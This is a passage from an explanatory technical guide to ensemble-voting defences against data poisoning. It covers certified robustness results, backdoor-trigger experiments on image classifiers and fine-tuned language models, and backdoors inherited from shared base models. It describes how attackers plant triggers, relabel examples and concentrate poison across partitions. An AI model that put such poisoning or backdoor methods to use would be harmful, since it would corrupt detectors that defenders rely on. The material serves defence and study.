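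A certificate can also cover the timing of an attack. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) describes a method that limits how many votes the data from a given period can influence. For each input, the team can calculate how early an attack must have begun, or how long it must have lasted, to be able to change the verdict. This would suit a team that knows an intruder had access for two weeks in June but not how many alerts the intruder altered.

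## What voting costs and what the experiments measured

A vote of *k* models can withstand at most *k*/2 changes to the training data, so a stronger guarantee needs more models. But doubling the number of models halves the training data for each one, and models trained on less data make more mistakes.

### More votes, less data for each

Suppose a detector chooses between two answers, and a share *p* of its *k* models vote correctly on a particular attack. The correct answer then leads by (2*p* − 1)*k* votes. Each poisoned example can reduce that lead by two votes, so the answer stays correct with up to about *k*(*p* − ½) poisoned examples. The table applies this formula to a dataset of 100,000 alerts, using invented values of *p*.

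| Models | Alerts per model | Share voting correctly | Poisoned alerts withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | 82% | about 16 |
| 200 | 500 | 70% | about 40 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 55% | about 50 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 51% | about 20 |

Adding models strengthens the guarantee until the loss of agreement among them outweighs the extra votes. Accuracy starts to fall before that point. If 55% of the models recognise a typical attack, fewer than half will recognise many of the harder ones, so the ensemble will miss those even when nobody has poisoned the data.

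### Certified results on three image collections

In 2020, Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's small photographs and GTSRB's German traffic signs, which fall into 43 classes. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified. The attacker can make that many changes separately for each test image.

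| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
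| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The best result on MNIST withstands 509 changes, more than 50 times as many as the best result on CIFAR-10, which withstands 9, although the two datasets are similar in size. The gap comes from the number of models, because the lead required is a similar share of the votes on both datasets. Withstanding 509 changes takes a lead of about 1,018 votes, or 34% of 3,000 models, and withstanding 9 takes a lead of about 18, or 36% of 50 models. MNIST models reached this level of agreement after training on 20 images each, while CIFAR-10 models needed 1,000. Harder data therefore allows fewer partitions, which makes the guarantee smaller.

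On the traffic signs, the vote was right 89.2% of the time with 50 models, each of which had about 18 images per class. With 100 models and 9 images per class, it was right only 55.9% of the time.

The variant that defends against attackers who can change only labels did much better on the harder datasets, because its models first learn from all the images without labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, each model had 50 labelled images but was right 75.8% of the time, compared with 23.2% in the ordinary version. The vote was right 89.0% of the time, and for half of the test images it withstood 392 changed labels. On the traffic signs, the vote of 400 models was right 95.8% of the time and withstood 176 changed labels for half of the images.

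Telling 1s from 7s in MNIST is an even easier task. Using a specialised form of this variant, Levine and Feizi certified every correctly classified image, 95.5% of the total, against changes to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels. This was probably possible because the images already fall into two clear groups, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is which.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

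Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit that would apply to every defence, including ones nobody has invented. Suppose the most data-efficient learning method needs *n* clean examples to classify a particular input correctly. The conjecture is that with *N* training examples, any defence can tolerate at most

Θ(*N*/*n*)

poisoned ones, where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Beyond that, an attacker who knows what clean data looks like, and can both insert and delete examples, can make the answer no better than a guess.

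If the alert team has 100,000 alerts and the best method needs 2,000 of them to recognise a certain attack, the limit is of the order of 50 poisoned alerts. If it needs only 100, the limit is of the order of 1,000. The limit varies by input because some are easier to learn than others. In MNIST, for example, 1s are usually easier than 8s.

The argument for the conjecture compares two possible worlds. Suppose one alert in 10,000 shows a particular kind of password theft, and nothing else in the data reveals whether it is harmful. The correct label for these alerts is "attack" in one world and "benign" in the other. A learner has to see roughly 10,000 alerts before it meets one that distinguishes the two worlds, so *n* is about 10,000. A dataset of *N* = 100,000 alerts contains about ten such examples. An attacker who relabels those ten makes the data from one world look just like the data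 from the other, and no method that relies on this data alone can then be right in both. The limit is therefore about *N*/*n* = 10 poisoned examples.

Wang and colleagues proved the rule for several simplified tasks, including one where the learner has to memorise each input separately and one where each class forms a round cloud of points. The rule remains a conjecture for real data, and nobody knows *n* for the best possible method. The memorisation proof also covers only learners for which swapping two labels in the training data swaps the answers too. A model that learned in pre-training that stealing passwords is an attack doesn't meet this condition.

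If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence. The team can divide its data into about *N*/*n* partitions, each just large enough to train a decent model, and the vote will withstand on the order of *N*/*n* changes. The constant factor matters in practice: with 50 partitions of CIFAR-10, the vote withstood 9 changes for half of the images. But a team that wants a much stronger guarantee would do better to look for models that learn from fewer examples than for a better way of counting votes.

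Wang and colleagues tried this by changing the data augmentation (the altered copies of each image used in training). They report that this doubled the certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB without reducing accuracy. The overlapping training sets of Finite Aggregation and the second round of voting in run-off elections have also raised the guarantees, so the 2020 figures in the table are out of date as a measure of what voting can achieve.

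### Training time, running time and accuracy

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested voting on a much larger dataset, a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They reduced each image to 64 by 64 pixels and compared a single model with ensembles of 3 to 16 models.

The larger ensembles used narrower models to save computation. The computation in most layers of a neural network grows with the square of the layer's width, so a model a quarter as wide needs about a sixteenth as much. Running sixteen such models should take about as much computation as running one full-width model. Training them should take less than training the full-width model, because each image trains only one of the sixteen.

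Training 16 models took 2.9 hours in total on one graphics processor, compared with 5.3 hours for the single model. The ensemble was slower to run, taking 77.9 seconds to classify 50,000 images compared with 13.6 seconds for the single model, because some parts of the network, such as the final layer for 1,000 classes, shrink less than the rest. A detector with only two possible answers has a much smaller final layer, so that layer should add less time.

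The loss of accuracy was a bigger problem. The single model was right 52.5% of the time, an ensemble of three 35.9% and an ensemble of 16 only 18.3%. Using narrower models accounted for little of the drop. A single half-width model trained on all the data still scored 50.7%, but an ensemble of four half-width models, each trained on a quarter of the data, scored 32.1%. On an easier task, where an answer counts as correct if the right class is among 100 guesses, accuracy fell from 97.0% with the single model to 83.2% with 16 models.

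A large dataset doesn't necessarily allow many partitions. ImageNet has about 1,280 images per class, and dividing them among 16 models leaves 80 each. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest safe number of models by dividing the dataset's size by the number of examples one model needs for acceptable accuracy. The alert team could train a single model on 2,000 of its 100,000 alerts before deciding whether to train 50. If that model is poor, voting may not improve accuracy enough. On MNIST, voting raised accuracy from half for a single model to 93.4% for the ensemble, but on ImageNet it added only 3 to 8 percentage points.

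### Backdoors larger than the guarantee covers

With 16 models, no certificate can cover more than 8 changes. Wang and Feizi also tested attacks that made far more changes than that. They put a black square, either 16 pixels wide or a single pixel, in the centre of randomly chosen training images and labelled these images as the attacker's chosen class. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Poisoned images | Large square, one model | Large square, 16 models | Single pixel, one model | Single pixel, 16 models |
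|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Voting almost eliminated the single-pixel backdoor, even with 3,843 poisoned images, hundreds of times more than any certificate could cover. Each model received about 240 of them, too few to learn such a faint trigger. Against the large square, voting helped with 32 poisoned images but hardly at all with 384, when each model received about 24.

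Splitting the data reduces the number of poisoned images each model sees, but not their share of its data. Voting therefore helps beyond the guarantee only if an attack gets weaker when the dataset shrinks and the poisoned share stays the same. Wang and Feizi call this effect "poisoning overfitting", because the model memorises its few poisoned examples without learning a trigger that works on new images.

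The team also cannot test a single model and work out the ensemble's resistance from each model's share of the poisoned images. With 128 large-square images, each of the 16 models saw about 8, yet the attack succeeded more often than one using 32 images against the single model. A plausible reason is that each partition held less clean data, though the 16 models were also narrower and less accurate.

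These attacks were simple, and the poisoned images fell into partitions at random. An attacker who can predict the hash could concentrate them in just over half of the partitions. Wang and Feizi compute the hash with randomly chosen weights instead of a plain sum of pixels, which should make this harder as long as the weights stay secret.

### Random label errors in malware and spam data

Security researchers tried voting well before anyone proved a guarantee for it. In 2011, Biggio and colleagues tested bagging on a spam filter and a detector of web intrusions. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) ran a more detailed test in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, comparing a single random forest with ensembles of up to 21 forests. A random forest is already a collection of decision trees that vote, but each tree can draw on the whole training set.

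The malware dataset has 11,607 training examples, which record the system calls of Android apps, and the spam dataset has 2,901. Anisetti and colleagues flipped the labels of randomly chosen examples and measured accuracy on clean test data, averaged over five runs.

| Labels flipped | Malware, one forest | Malware, 21 forests | Spam, one forest | Spam, 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 94.9% | 90.1% |
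| 10% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 88.8% | 90.9% |
| 25% | 87.7% | 96.9% | 86.8% | 91.3% |

When 35% of the malware labels (about 4,060) were wrong, the single forest's accuracy fell to 76.3%, while the ensemble still scored 96.2%. By comparison, a certificate for 21 models can cover at most 10 false labels. On spam, however, the ensemble was less accurate than the single forest until more than 10% of the labels were wrong. A team that expects only a few hundred false labels among thousands would have lost accuracy by using the ensemble.

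These results provide little evidence about whether voting prevents blind spots created by an attacker. Random errors tend to cancel out in a vote because they vary, but an attacker who wants the detector to miss one kind of attack introduces the same error in similar examples every time. A single forest with simpler trees might also have ignored much of the random noise.

Anisetti and colleagues also changed how examples are assigned to the models. After hashing, they deal the examples out in turn so that every forest gets about the same number. But an inserted example can then shift others to different forests, so the proof for Deep Partition Aggregation no longer covers insertions. It can still cover changed labels, because the hash doesn't use labels.

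### Assigning examples by estimated risk

Mauri, Apolloni and Damiani (2023), from the same universities, tried to improve on random assignment in *Robust ML model ensembles via risk-driven anti-clustering of training data* by estimating which examples an attacker would be most likely to relabel. They look for examples near the boundary between classes, where a false label does the most damage. They fit a linear classifier, mark the examples that determine its boundary as the riskiest, remove them and repeat until they have ten levels of risk. They then divide similar and risky examples among different models. If an attacker relabels one of them, its correctly labelled neighbours still train the other models.

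They tested 15 models on MNIST's 1s and 7s, changing labels from 1 to 7 and starting with the riskiest images.

| Labels flipped | One model | Random assignment | Assignment by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| 20% | 95.2% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 57.3% | 59.1% | 53.6% |

With 20% of the data poisoned, random assignment was no better than a single model, while assignment by risk kept a small lead. At 30%, all three collapsed. About half of the images are 1s, so well over half of the 1s were labelled 7, and voting can't correct the error when most of the 1s are mislabelled.

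The researchers also tested five models on 4,465 half-second recordings of harmful and harmless programs, with some harmful ones relabelled as harmless. With 20% of the labels flipped, 76.8% of test predictions stayed the same for a single model, 82.1% for random assignment and 89.7% for assignment by risk. At 30%, random assignment did slightly better than assignment by risk.

Mauri and colleagues call this share "certified accuracy", but it only measures the effect of one attack and doesn't prove anything about others. Wrong predictions that stay wrong also raise it. The malware figures are noisy, since the single model kept more of its predictions with 10% of the labels flipped than with 5%. On clean data, that model was only about 82% accurate, compared with around 95% in earlier work.

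The most recent of these studies, *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025), combines three signs of risk: closeness to the boundary, disagreement with neighbouring examples, and position relative to the centre of each class. It either spreads the risky examples evenly across the models or sends the riskiest to one model, which the others can outvote. The attacks relabelled 2% to 11% of the training data so that the detector would miss more of the target class, such as spam. The ensembles had 3 to 33 models, and the researchers measured recall, the share of the target class that the detector catches.

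On the spam data, the best version of the 2025 method caught 2.0 percentage points more than a single model on average, a small improvement on the 1.4 points for the 2022 method, which assigns examples by hash. The advantage over a single model rose to 4.7 points when at least 6% of the labels were false. When 5% or less were false, the risk-based ensembles were on average half a point worse than a single model. One version, which sent every example with any sign of risk to the same model, was 46.8 points worse.

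The comparison also favours the new method, because Bena and colleagues set different risk thresholds for the two attacks, and a real defender wouldn't know which attack to prepare for.

Another experiment tested how well the idea could work if the defender knew exactly which examples were poisoned. On the spam data, a single model trained on everything caught 80.4%, an ensemble that confined the poison to one model caught 84.5%, and a single model trained after the poison was deleted caught 87.4%.

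On Musk2, a small dataset for recognising musk molecules, the ensemble did worse than no defence. It caught 72.2%, compared with 79.3% for a single model trained on the poisoned data and 84.1% for one trained after deletion. The poisoned examples came from a few regions of the data, so confining them to one model left the others with few examples from those regions. The training set had only 1,525 examples, so splitting it hurt performance more.

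Khalifa University's *A Smarter Way to Protect Machine Learning from Tampered Data* (2025), a summary of the research, acknowledges that the method has limits when the bad data clusters together. Poisoned data meant to hide one password-stealing technique would probably cluster like this, because the attacker has to relabel similar examples.

Risk-based assignment also loses the mathematical guarantee, because each example's risk depends on a classifier trained on the whole dataset. A single poisoned example could therefore change the assignment of many others and affect every model in the vote.

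## Whether voting protects fine-tuned language models

In the experiments on images, malware and spam, the voting models started untrained. A language model has already learned a good deal before fine-tuning, so a much smaller partition might be enough to fine-tune it. But voters that start from the same weights also share the faults in those weights. Only a few studies have tested voting on fine-tuned language models.

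### Dividing words instead of examples

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2024) divides the words of each example among the models instead of dividing the examples. A hash function assigns every word to one of *m* groups. Each training text becomes *m* shorter texts with the same label, and each model trains on the words from one group. The ensemble splits a new input in the same way before voting. If "Alice" falls into group 3, only the third model receives that word, even if the attacker has poisoned a thousand examples. The method also sorts the words within each group, so the attacker can't use word order as a trigger.

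The certificate has the same form as the one for Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), but it counts trigger words instead of poisoned examples. With seven models, it can cover a trigger of at most three words.

False labels still reach every model, and the theorem guarantees only that the trigger won't add to the damage they do. In the alert example, six of the seven models would train on Alice's attacks without her name but still labelled "benign". Enough correctly labelled attacks by other users should outweigh these. But the name and address of her computer may appear in the same alerts, and each would count as another trigger word. The method also can't isolate a blind spot with no trigger, such as a failure to flag a particular way of stealing passwords.

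Pei and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, and compared their method with DPA and bagging. The table shows the share of test texts for which each method gave both a correct answer and a certificate against a one-word trigger.

| Dataset | Poisoned share | TextGuard | DPA | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 39.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Film reviews | 10% | 36.2% | 0% | 0% |
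| Toxic language | 1% | 62.3% | 12.4% | 5.2% |
| Toxic language | 10% | 60.1% | 0% | 0% |
| News topics | 1% | 75.9% | 0% | 0% |
| News topics | 10% | 75.0% | 0% | 0% |

DPA did badly because its guarantee has to cover every poisoned example. One per cent of the 5,823 toxic-language texts is 58 examples, so DPA needs at least 116 partitions of about 50 texts each.

TextGuard loses accuracy because each model sees only part of every text. With 10% of the toxic-language data poisoned, an ensemble of seven models got 76.1% of the tested texts right without the trigger, against 96.9% for a single undefended model. With a one-word trigger, the undefended model got almost none right, while the ensemble's answers were certified correct for 56.2% of the texts. With a three-word trigger, the certified share fell to 12.3%.

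Pei and colleagues also built a more accurate version, which the certificate doesn't cover. It separates only suspected trigger words and gives each model the full text when it votes. This version had about 91% accuracy on the same data and reduced attack success to 12.1% for a rare-word trigger and 44.2% for one based on sentence structure.

### Five hundred adapters choosing a tool

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) tested voting over whole examples on a newer model. They split 50,000 examples of an agent choosing among 150 software tools into 500 partitions of 100. On each partition, they trained a LoRA adapter for OLMo-2, an open model with a billion weights, and the adapters voted on which tool to use.

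In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble choose a different valid tool. The highest possible guarantee with 500 models is about 250 examples, so the adapters were almost unanimous in at least half of the cases. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, and the model without fine-tuning did so 40% of the time.

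This is the most encouraging result for voting on language models, but Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much splitting the data reduces accuracy. They also report accuracy and certificates separately. A third of the choices were wrong, and wrong choices can have large certificates too, so the share of cases that were both correct and certified at the median level could be as low as 17%.

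With 100 examples for 150 tools, each adapter saw less than one example per tool on average, so much of its ability to choose tools must have come from pre-training. The shared base model may explain some of the agreement, but probably not all of it. When Ghitu and Wicker trained only the last three layers, which leaves the model closer to its base, the median certificate fell to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

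### Helper models that absorb the trigger

An ensemble can also help during training, without voting. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Graf, Liu and Chen, 2024) describes Nested Product of Experts, which trains a main model together with several small helpers. The helpers learn the link between the trigger and the false label, so the main model is less likely to learn it. After training, the team discards the helpers and uses only the main model.

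During training, the method combines their predictions as

*p* = softmax(log *r* + β*q*),

where *r* is the main model's probabilities, *q* is a weighted sum of the helpers' log-probabilities, β sets the helpers' influence and softmax turns the result into probabilities. Suppose the main model gives one of Alice's attacks a score of +2, which means an 88% probability of "attack", but its label is "benign". Training the main model alone would push the score down by 0.88 units. If the helpers have learned to associate Alice with "benign" and contribute −5, the combined score is −3 and the probability of "attack" is 5%. The push on the main model is then only 0.05.

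Graf and colleagues tested the method on BERT with 5% to 30% of the data poisoned. On film reviews, it reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 99.8% to 7.2%, slightly below the 8.3% for a model trained on clean data. It was less effective against a trigger based on writing style, which still worked 61.3% of the time, compared with 86.4% without the defence and 17.4% for the clean model.

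The method has no certificate, and it needs helpers that learn the trigger better than the main model does. Graf and colleagues first trained the helpers on artificial examples of the same types of trigger they later tested. On one set of questions, a sentence-structure trigger worked 99.8% of the time without this training and 4.2% with it. They also suggest that a higher poisoning rate makes the trigger easier for the helpers to learn. If so, 250 poisoned examples among 100,000 could be harder to stop than the much larger shares in these tests.

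### Five poisoned examples in each partition

Suppose an attacker adds 250 poisoned alerts to a dataset of about 100,000, and the team trains 50 models on about 2,000 alerts each. Each partition receives about five poisoned alerts. The expected number of partitions that receive none is

50 × (49/50)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.3.

A certificate for 50 models covers at most 25 insertions, so it guarantees nothing here. The vote might still work if five poisoned examples are too few to change a model. None of these studies tested that, so what follows is an inference.

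The success of the triggered backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied depended on the number of poisoned examples. This favours voting, because splitting the data leaves each model with fewer of them. Their rough formula for Llama gives a backdoor success rate of 86% for 250 poisoned examples in 100,000, but only about 2% for 5 in 2,000, the average if that data were split into 50 partitions. By chance, one or two partitions would receive ten or more poisoned examples, and the formula gives a success rate of 16% for ten, but the backdoor would still almost never change the ensemble's verdict. The backdoors that Lelle trained on fewer than 20 poisoned examples often failed too.

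An attacker who can predict the hash could concentrate the poison in half of the partitions. By the same formula, an 80% success rate would then take about 31 poisoned examples per partition, or roughly 800 in total, which is more than 20 times the 34 needed for a single model trained on all the data.

Adapters may further increase the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA were more resistant to backdoors than fully fine-tuned models on most of the datasets tested. But they lost more accuracy than fully fine-tuned models when the poison was meant to damage overall performance.

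If the poisoned fraction matters instead, splitting the data doesn't help, because each partition is still 0.25% poisoned. That fraction might be too small to affect even a single model. The danger is greater when the relevant examples are rare. Suppose the dataset contains 300 cases of one password-stealing technique, 250 of them falsely labelled "benign". Each partition then receives about five false labels and one correct one, so all 50 models are as exposed as a single model trained on all the data. Voting would help only if six examples were too few to override what the models learned in pre-training.

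An attack by Ghitu and Wicker seems relevant to this question. They poisoned 10% of a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers, so that a trigger phrase would make models mention a chosen company, politician or topic. They compared single models with ensembles of 20 models, each trained on a twentieth of the data, that voted on each token. The ensemble mentioned the target less often in all 24 comparisons. The attack raised mentions by up to 48.9 percentage points in the single models but by at most 5.7 in the ensembles.

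This doesn't show that the individual voters resisted the poison. For two of the three types of model, each voter processed about 20,000 examples during training, counting repeats, so it encountered about 2,000 poisoned ones, far more than five. Token voting can also remove a behaviour that every voter has learned. If each model mentions Tesla in 30% of its answers, most models will usually produce another word at any given point, so "Tesla" loses the vote. Ghitu and Wicker don't report how often the individual voters mentioned the target.

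The image experiments also give reason for caution, because the large-square backdoor usually survived the vote with only about eight poisoned images per model.

The alert team could test the inference by planting 250 copies of its own trigger in a trial dataset and training 50 adapters. It should then count how many adapters change their votes, because the final verdict alone wouldn't show how close the attack came to succeeding. In a second trial, the team should relabel most examples of one rare kind of attack, without adding a trigger.

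### A certificate against 250 insertions

The correct answer needs a lead of about 500 votes to guarantee that 250 inserted examples cannot change the verdict. If 90% of *k* models choose the correct answer, the lead is 0.8*k*, so *k* must be about 625.

| Share of models that agree | Models needed | Alerts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 200 |
| 90% | 625 | 160 |
| 80% | 833 | 120 |
| 70% | 1,250 | 80 |

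Whether 160 alerts are enough depends on how much the base model already knows. The tool-choosing adapters improved a lot with only 100 examples each, and Lelle's detector was accurate after training on a few hundred. But if 3% of the alerts are attacks, each partition has only about five, of all kinds. If one kind of attack appears 100 times in the whole dataset, about 85% of the partitions contain no example of it. The models trained on those partitions would have to recognise it from pre-training or from its similarity to other attacks.

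A team could test this with little compute by training 20 adapters on 160 alerts each and measuring how often they agree on verified attacks. If only 70% of the models vote correctly on an important kind of attack, an ensemble of 625 would guarantee the correct verdict against about 125 insertions instead of 250.

### Training and running 625 adapters

Training 625 adapters should take about as much computation as training one on all the data, because each alert trains only one adapter. Ghitu and Wicker report that a team could train and deploy 500 adapters for the small base model they used in under two hours on one graphics processor. Storage is also manageable, since 625 adapters would take up about 22 gigabytes at 35 megabytes each, the size LoRA's developers reported for a GPT-3 adapter.

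Running the adapters is the slow part. One tool choice took 0.3 seconds without fine-tuning and 150 seconds with 500 adapters running one after another on a single processor. At that speed, 625 adapters would need about 188 seconds per alert, and 10,000 alerts a day would keep 22 processors busy around the clock. Splitting the adapters across more processors would shorten the wait for each verdict but wouldn't reduce the total computation. A one-word verdict should be quicker to generate than a tool call, while a larger base model would be slower. Training only the last three layers made Ghitu and Wicker's ensemble up to 5.9 times as fast, because the adapters could share the computation in the earlier layers, but it lowered accuracy and weakened the certificates.

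Averaging all the adapters into one would avoid this drawback, but it would also remove the limit on each partition's influence. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 organisations that repeatedly averaged adapters with their neighbours. A single attacker's backdoor spread until it worked 78% of the time in the worst-affected honest organisation, which had never trained on a poisoned example. In their defence, participants vote on whether to reject an adapter rather than on the model's answers. This reduced the backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. They designed the defence for backdoors that make a model refuse requests, so detecting a backdoor that produces a "benign" verdict would need a different test.

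A team can instead train one new model on the ensemble's answers, so that it has only one model to run. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) did this with two to four models, each trained on data from a different source. In one experiment, both original models learned to end answers with a joke, but each also learned a different unwanted opening word from its own source. The new model kept the joke marker in 301 of 320 answers, compared with 305 when the original models generated answers together, and never used either opening word. However, the certificate no longer holds, since even one changed answer in the new training set could affect the new model.

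### A backdoor in the shared base model

All these adapters modify the same base model. If its weights already contain a backdoor, every voter inherits it, and splitting the fine-tuning data does not prevent this. The certificate covers only changes to the fine-tuning data, so the ensemble could wrongly vote 625 to 0 for "benign" and still have a perfect certificate.

Fine-tuning on clean examples may not remove the backdoor. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tested LoRA on language models with backdoors already in their weights, including RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. After fine-tuning, attack success was typically still close to 100%. Small partitions may make backdoors even harder to remove. Training on 100,000 clean examples almost completely removed one backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, but a voter trained on 160 alerts receives far less corrective training.

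The team could use several base models from different developers. Suppose it trains ten adapters on each of five base models, giving each adapter its own partition, and all 50 vote "attack". If one base model has a backdoor that turns its ten votes to "benign", the result is still 40 to 10. Even if ties go to "benign", the verdict would stay "attack" if 14 poisoned alerts each flipped one more vote. This protects the team only if the base models don't share a backdoor, but two developers may have trained on the same poisoned web pages or on text generated by the same model. Weaker base models would also vote less accurately.

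### Voting on verdicts and voting on text

An alert detector suits voting because its answers are easy to count. If 50 models each write a paragraph explaining an alert, they may produce 50 different paragraphs, even if they all agree about what happened. The vote then has no meaningful winner, and the certificate is zero.

Ghitu and Wicker avoid this problem by having the models vote on one token at a time. Each vote is based on the text so far, and the winning token is added before the next vote. But one changed token changes the context for every later vote, so the guarantee for a passage is only as strong as the guarantee for its weakest token. With 20 models trained on human preferences and simple majority voting, a guarantee against one changed training example covered about the first six tokens of an answer on average. A guarantee against nine changes covered less than one token. Run-off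 voting extended the guarantee against one change to about eight tokens.

A weaker certificate guarantees that poisoning can't make the ensemble produce a particular harmful text. It held for 20 to 25 tokens against one change and 8 to 9 tokens against nine changes. It is useful when the team can list the outputs it fears, such as a command that deletes files, but it doesn't rule out the same harm in different words.

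Narang and colleagues use agreement between models instead of a simple majority. One of their rules changes the base model's probability for a token only if every model pushes it in the same direction, and then only by the smallest of those changes. In one test, up to three of four models had trained on bad medical advice as well as on sorting users' requests by purpose. A new model trained on the four models' combined output gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of its answers to medical questions. It sorted 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model.

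Requiring unanimity, though, lets any one source block a behaviour. When one of four sources left out the jokes, a unanimous rule produced none in 128 answers. Requiring agreement from only three sources restored 104, but in the medical test the same relaxation let through bad advice in 36 of 80 answers when three sources taught it. Different wording can also hide agreement. When one source introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the unanimous rule produced only 5 markers in 128 answers. Comparing the meaning of short continuations raised this to 111. None of these rules comes with a certificate against poisoned examples.

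The alert team can avoid most of these problems by asking each model for a verdict in a fixed format and counting only the verdicts. If analysts also want an explanation, the team can show one from a model that voted with the majority. The certificate doesn't cover that explanation, which could contain a false reason or a harmful recommendation if that model was poisoned, so no automatic action should depend on it.
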